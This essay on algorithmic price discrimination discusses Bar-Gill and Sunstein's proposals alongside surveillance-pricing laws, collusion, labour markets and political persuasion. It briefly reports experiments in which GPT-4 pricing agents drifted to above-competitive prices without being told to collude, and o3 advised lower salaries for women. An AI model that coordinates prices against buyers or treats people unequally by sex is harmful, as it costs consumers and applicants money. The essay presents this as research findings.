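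The protocols and tests require a lot of skilled work. According to CEME, Bar-Gill and Sunstein propose in the book that regulators develop "policing algorithms" to monitor sellers' pricing algorithms. They argue that the task is smaller than it looks because a handful of large technology firms and a small number of developers supply the market. The FTC's finding that six companies had at least 250 clients between them gives this some support. But clients can feed the same software different data and set it different goals, so inspecting one product wouldn't necessarily show how every client uses it.

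In the CEME review, Akinbusoye considers the proposal coherent but doubts that governments could carry it out. He says it assumes a regulator with enough technical skill and independence to keep pace with commercial AI. He also points out that large technology firms help fund election campaigns and have close relationships with elected officials, which may make strict oversight less likely. He thinks poorer countries may face further obstacles, including weaker regulators and less data infrastructure.

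Recent American experience supports Akinbusoye's concern about independence. The FTC's inquiry into surveillance pricing slowed when the agency's leadership changed in January 2025, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the ban on abusive financial practices, dropped many of its cases that year. But political will has been stronger outside Washington than his argument suggests. Hepner (2026), who has worked on such legislation, told the Senate hearing in August that lawmakers had introduced versions of it in dozens of local, state and federal jurisdictions.

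### The laws legislators have chosen

New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025 (Regulatory Oversight, *New York Begins Enforcing Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act*, 2025). A business that uses personal data to set individual prices must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." Retailers challenged the Act early on, but a federal court left the requirement in place in October 2025 in *National Retail Federation v. James*, according to Ecer's *The Political Economy of Widespread Algorithmic Retail Price Discrimination* (2026).

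The book's mildest remedy is to notify shoppers that the seller used their data, without disclosing which data or whether it raised or lowered the price. The notice might still help when prices are based on past purchases, because buyers do better in that case if they know about the practice.

New York's disclosure act is easier to enforce than the book's tests, because the state doesn't have to prove that consumers were harmed. The penalty is up to $1,000 per violation, according to Fenwick's *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny*, but the attorney general must first send a cease-and-desist letter (Proskauer, 2026). In January 2026 the attorney general's office asked Instacart for information about its price variations, according to Duane Morris' *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is in Effect* (2026). The card issuer would probably be exempt, because the act doesn't cover financial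 institutions subject to federal financial-privacy law (Proskauer, 2026).

New Jersey went further in July 2026. Its Fair Price Protection Act prohibits prices based on personal data that sellers collect online or through in-store sensors, cameras and biometric monitoring, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). The state also paused new electronic shelf labels for one year, as PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026) reports.

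The New York City Council approved its own ban by 44 votes to 5 on 12 November 2026, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that the bill exempts genuine discounts, including loyalty programmes and reductions for students and veterans. The exemptions preserve some of the benefits that Bar-Gill and Sunstein worry about losing. They may also give sellers a way round the ban, since a high list price with personal discounts can produce the same result as personalised prices. The exemptions' effect will depend largely on what the city accepts as "legitimate and transparent".

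Both measures resemble the strictest remedy in the book, which Bar-Gill and Sunstein would reserve for egregious cases. A ban is practical because nobody needs to measure bias or argue about regression controls. But it also prohibits price differences based on wealth or taste, which Sunstein told Ritholtz are basically acceptable. And a ban on charging people different amounts for the same product doesn't prevent targeting, because a seller could still steer biased buyers towards a worse product at a uniform price.

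Ecer, an economist, complains that opponents of price discrimination have no coherent account of why it is unfair, and worries that a public backlash will lead to hasty price controls. Bar-Gill and Sunstein offer one, though mainly for prices that exploit consumers' mistakes.

Sunstein told Ritholtz in June 2025 that neither Europe nor the US had "put their regulatory finger on the actual problem", by which he meant the exploitation of ignorance and bias. The American pricing laws passed since then don't change that, because they apply whether or not the buyer has made a mistake. The same criticism applies to the EU's rule, in force since 2022, that sellers must disclose automated personalised pricing. But his remark is less fair to Europe, because since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that use manipulative techniques to impair people's ability to make informed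 decisions, or that exploit vulnerabilities arising from age, disability or social or economic situation. These prohibitions are close to the problem Sunstein describes, although they apply only when the system causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, and an extra $450 in credit-card interest might not qualify.

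## Applying the method to race and sex, collusion, work and politics

Bar-Gill and Sunstein designed their method for cases where a seller profits from a shopper's mistake about a product. Applying it to other uses of algorithms requires asking who is in the shopper's position and whether anyone is making a mistake.

### Race and sex

Most earlier research on harmful algorithms dealt with racial and sex discrimination. In 2023 Bar-Gill and colleagues acknowledged the concern about discrimination but argued that in consumer markets algorithms will "often, though not always" reduce it. A salesperson may dislike some customers, or use their race or sex to guess what they will pay. Software built to maximise profit isn't influenced by such dislikes, and if it has good data on each person, it doesn't need to use race or sex to predict what they will pay.

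The guess can be expensive for the customer. For *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car* (1995), Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent testers with identical scripts to Chicago dealerships. The final offers to Black men were about $1,100 higher than to white men.

An invented example shows what an algorithm would change. A product costs 30 to supply and is worth 60 to everyone, but one-fifth of group A and half of group B wrongly think it is worth 100. The groups are the same size, and the seller has no competitors.

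| How the seller sets prices | Average price paid, A | Average price paid, B | Average gain or loss, A | Average gain or loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price for everyone | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| One price for each group | 60 | 100 | 0 | −20 |
| One price for each person | 68 | 80 | −8 | −20 |

A seller who knows only each buyer's group charges members of B 100, and the half of B who judge the product correctly don't buy. If the seller instead uses an algorithm that ignores group and predicts what each person will pay, the gap in average prices between the groups falls from 40 to 12. Racial discrimination falls, as the authors predict, but nobody in B is better off, and a fifth of A now overpay by 40.

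The benchmark matters here too. Harvard Magazine notes that raising a price because of a customer's race or sex is already illegal. If sellers obeyed that law and charged everyone 60 before the algorithm, the algorithm creates a gap of 12. So Bar-Gill and Sunstein's claim is most plausible where people haggle, as they do over cars, and least plausible in a supermarket that used to charge everyone the same price.

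Bar-Gill and colleagues grant several exceptions. One is a group with less access to information or advice, as the gap of 12 illustrates. Another is biased training data, and a third is a proxy, an input that stands in for race. In *The Tiger Mom Tax*, Julia Angwin and Jeff Larson (2015) found a proxy at the Princeton Review, a test-preparation company that priced online tutoring by postcode. Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to be quoted a higher price, although the company said it did not intend this.

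Evidence from mortgages only partly supports Bar-Gill and Sunstein's argument. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Robert Bartlett and co-authors (2022) estimated that Black and Latino borrowers in the United States pay over $450 million a year more in interest than white borrowers who pose the same risk. On conventional loans, the gap was about as large at online lenders that rely on algorithms as at other lenders, but on some government-insured loans it was smaller at the online lenders.

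Language models raise a different problem because they can respond to a person's sex without any commercial reason. Aleksandra Sorokovikova and co-authors (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked several models what salary a job applicant should request. For a senior medical post in Denver, OpenAI's o3 suggested $400,000 for a man and $280,000 for an otherwise identical woman. The model was giving advice, not selling anything, and newer models have since replaced it, so the result doesn't refute a claim about profit-seeking sellers. But it does show that a lack of animus doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

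Sunstein has been more cautious elsewhere. *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), which he wrote with three co-authors, concedes that "as applied today, algorithms can increase the risk of discrimination". It mainly argues that an algorithm has to be specified far more exactly than a human decision, so investigators can test it in ways they can't test a salesperson. For example, they could change only the applicant's sex and run the program again. That benefit depends on the legal changes the paper asks for. The remedies suit discrimination cases well, since the transparency protocols work for race as they do for present bias, and discrimination law already supplies the legal claim that a present-biased borrower lacks.

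### Mistakes the algorithm creates

Algorithms can also create or deepen false beliefs, the subject of the book's fourth chapter. A platform might exploit availability bias, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, by showing someone a run of burglary stories before an advertisement for alarms. Sunstein told Ritholtz it would be "child's play" for AI to use people's known susceptibilities to get them excited about bad investments. He had asked ChatGPT to describe him after what he thought were dozens of conversations, and found some of the answers "scarily precise".

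Personalised pricing makes this kind of persuasion more profitable. In the earlier example of a monopolist, suppose that advertising could raise buyers' overvaluation of the product from 10 to 50. A seller with a single price would earn 22 more per potential buyer, while one who personalises prices would earn 39.5 more, because it can charge each buyer for their full overvaluation. The second seller could therefore afford to spend nearly twice as much on misleading people.

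The tests for exploitation need adjusting here. A regulator who surveys the seller's customers will measure biases that the seller has already inflated, and may conclude that the algorithm only responds to biases people had before. A better test would compare these customers with a randomly chosen group who never saw the material. Companies often run such comparisons to learn whether their advertising works, so a regulator could ask for the results.

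### Pricing systems that coordinate

Rival sellers' software can harm consumers by keeping prices high, even if no consumer is mistaken. A perfectly informed driver who needs petrol still pays the higher price. Coordination can therefore do serious harm in an S market, and the book's main distinction is little help in identifying that harm.

The best-known evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to the authorities. Stephanie Assad and co-authors (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations that abruptly began to change prices more often, in different-sized steps, or faster after a rival's move. In their 2020 working paper, they estimated that margins rose by an average of 9% at adopting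 stations with local competitors, but didn't rise at those without. In areas with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% when both adopted, but didn't rise when only one did.

That pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped stations predict demand, since stations without competitors would have benefited too. The increase also took about a year to appear, which suggests that the systems gradually learned not to undercut each other. But Assad and co-authors inferred which stations had adopted the software and never observed it in operation, so the learning is an interpretation.

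Later experiments show that such learning can happen without any instruction to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put pairs of GPT-4 pricing agents into a simulated market and told each to pursue long-run profit. The agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went.

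Prices can rise even without collusion, as MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*. Suppose that two shops sell similar goods that cost them nothing, and that each sells 24 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If they set prices at the same moment, both charge 8. Suppose instead that one shop installs software that responds at once to its rival's price, while the other still sets its price once a week. The slow shop knows that its rival will respond immediately to any price cut, so it has less reason to cut. It charges about 8.57 and the fast shop about 8.14. Both earn more and all their customers pay more, although neither shop has agreed to anything or punished anyone. If they colluded fully, both would charge 12.

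American law deals better with agreements between competitors than with coordination that involves no agreement. In 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords, for pooling competitors' private data. In November 2025 the company accepted a proposed settlement restricting its use of such data. There is no equivalent claim against two shops whose software only reacts to public prices.

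Transparency, one of the book's favoured remedies, could make coordination worse. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that concrete suppliers charged. Prices rose by 15 to 20% within a year, according to *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* by Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard (1997). Publication had made it easier for sellers to watch each other. Regulators should probably inspect pricing algorithms in private. Limits on how quickly software may react to a rival would address the two-shop problem more directly.

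### Algorithms on the buyer's side

Buyers can use software too, but Bar-Gill and colleagues expected structural asymmetries to preserve the sellers' advantage. One might be that a seller learns from millions of transactions while a shopper makes only a few. Companies that build shopping assistants may also run shops or sell advertising, which gives them a reason to favour some products.

AI agents that can search, compare and pay weaken the first asymmetry, since one agent can learn from many shoppers. They also make it easier to compare offers, which strengthens competition, the strongest protection in the worked example. But Amine Allouah and co-authors (2025) found in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* that agents have exploitable biases too. In a mock online shop, a product's position on the page affected how often agents chose it, and sellers could sometimes win a much larger share of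 sales by rewording a description. Sellers can also try to keep agents out, as Amazon did when it sued Perplexity over its shopping agent in November 2025.

Agents are also likely to be better at correcting ignorance than wishful thinking. Someone who wrongly expects to visit the gym every week will ask for the best membership for a weekly visitor, and a loyal agent will find it. To prevent the mistake, the agent would have to look at the person's past behaviour and tell them they will probably go less often.

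### Workers and employers

Most of what is publicly known about the short labour chapter comes from secondhand accounts. According to CEME, Bar-Gill and Sunstein argue that employers increasingly use AI in hiring and setting wages, and that the gap in sophistication between employer and employee closely resembles the one between seller and consumer.

The method carries over well to wages, with the worker in the buyer's place. The most common mistake is probably about what other employers pay. Suppose a worker could earn 25 an hour elsewhere but believes the figure is 20. An employer whose software detects this can offer 20.50 and keep most of the difference. Workers who undervalue their alternatives therefore lose money, whereas shoppers who undervalue a product get a bargain.

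This mistake is common. In a study that the book cites, *Worker Beliefs about Outside Options* (2024), Simon Jäger and co-authors compared German workers' expectations with wage records. Workers whose pay would change by 10% if they changed jobs expected a change of only 1%, and those at low-paying firms underestimated wages elsewhere. After the researchers told them what similar workers earned, workers corrected their beliefs and revised their plans for job searches and pay negotiations. These results are more encouraging for disclosure than any of the credit-card evidence, though workers who plan to ask for a rise may not get one.

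Not all pay transparency helps workers. In *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* (2023), Zoë Cullen and Bobak Pakzad-Hurson found that American state laws protecting employees' right to discuss their salaries reduced wages by about 2%. Employers bargain harder when they know that one pay rise will prompt requests from everyone else. Information about other firms' wages doesn't have this drawback.

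Evidence that algorithms exploit workers' mistakes is as thin as the evidence that they exploit shoppers'. Reuben Binns and co-authors (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analysed 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in Britain. After Uber introduced variable pricing in 2023, its median share of fares rose from 25% to 29%, and drivers earned less per hour. Uber disputed the figures. The drivers may have understood the terms and had no better option. *Artificial Intelligence, Big Data, Algorithmic Management, and Labor Law* argues more broadly that algorithmic management tends to increase employers' power over workers, whether or not anyone is misinformed.

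The method fits hiring poorly because the employer makes the choice, so an applicant rejected by a program has made no mistake. The danger in hiring is that the program is unfair or inaccurate, and discrimination law deals with that more directly than a theory of exploited mistakes does.

### Voters

The politics chapter is also short, and Sunstein's June 2025 interview is the clearest public guide to its concerns. He told Ritholtz that people once worried about individuals choosing their own echo chambers, and that algorithms can now choose for them. If someone clicks on one side's articles about immigration, the platform supplies more, because "clicks are money". He added that feeds and language models could show people in Los Angeles a very different reality from people in Boise, Idaho, making it harder for them to understand one another and solve problems together. He called the threat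 to democracy "really significant".

Some of this goes beyond the book's own definition of harm. Sunstein also worries that a fan of the singer Olivia Rodrigo will hear only similar music and that tastes will become fixed. The fan may be fully informed and enjoy every song, so no one is exploiting a mistake. Sunstein objects to the effect on a culture, and on a person's tastes, when everyone gets what they already like.

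The parallel with shopping is weakest in politics. A voter pays no price that could be compared with what the vote is worth. Researchers can check whether someone knows the unemployment rate, but they have no agreed way to show that a person voted wrongly, because the vote also depends on values. The harm from a voter's error also falls almost entirely on other people, since a single vote hardly ever decides an election. Consumer surplus has no obvious political equivalent, and without one a regulator can't make the comparison the method depends on.

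Researchers can still measure narrower effects, and the results are mixed. Andrew Guess and co-authors (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, 2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election and found no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge. Tiziano Piccardi and co-authors (*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, 2025) raised or lowered the amount of hostile partisan content that X users saw for ten days during the 2024 campaign, which shifted their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. This evidence supports Sunstein's fear that people will "end up not liking each other very much" better than his fear of separate realities.

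Language models may not need to know much about a voter to be persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and co-authors (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference than the model's training and instructions did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. If these results hold outside experiments, the political danger lies less in personalisation, the book's subject, than in models that could mislead everyone with the same false claims.

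The same technology can also reduce hostility. Benjamin Lira, a researcher at the Wharton School, reports five studies of 3,960 American partisans in an abstract for a talk listed in the Weizenbaum Institute's *Upcoming Events*. Brief conversations with chatbots representing the other party reduced animosity, and people were much less keen to avoid a chatbot than a human opponent. But a company that earns money from clicks may have no reason to offer a chatbot designed to represent the other side.

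The remedies are harder to apply to politics than the diagnosis is. A regulator can tell a credit card issuer to limit the gap between two interest rates, but a government agency that decided which voters were misinformed and changed what they read would itself threaten self-government, and in the United States it would probably violate the First Amendment. Disclosing how feeds rank political material is safer because it leaves the judgement to readers.

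Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, who teach law at Boston University, see a different danger in a draft paper that Hendrix (2026) discusses in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*. In their view, the way AI is designed puts it at odds with the institutions a democracy depends on, such as universities, a free press and the rule of law. They doubt that the problem lies in individual readers. Their argument is much more sweeping than the book's and harder to test, but if they are right, correcting every voter's mistakes would still leave those institutions damaged.
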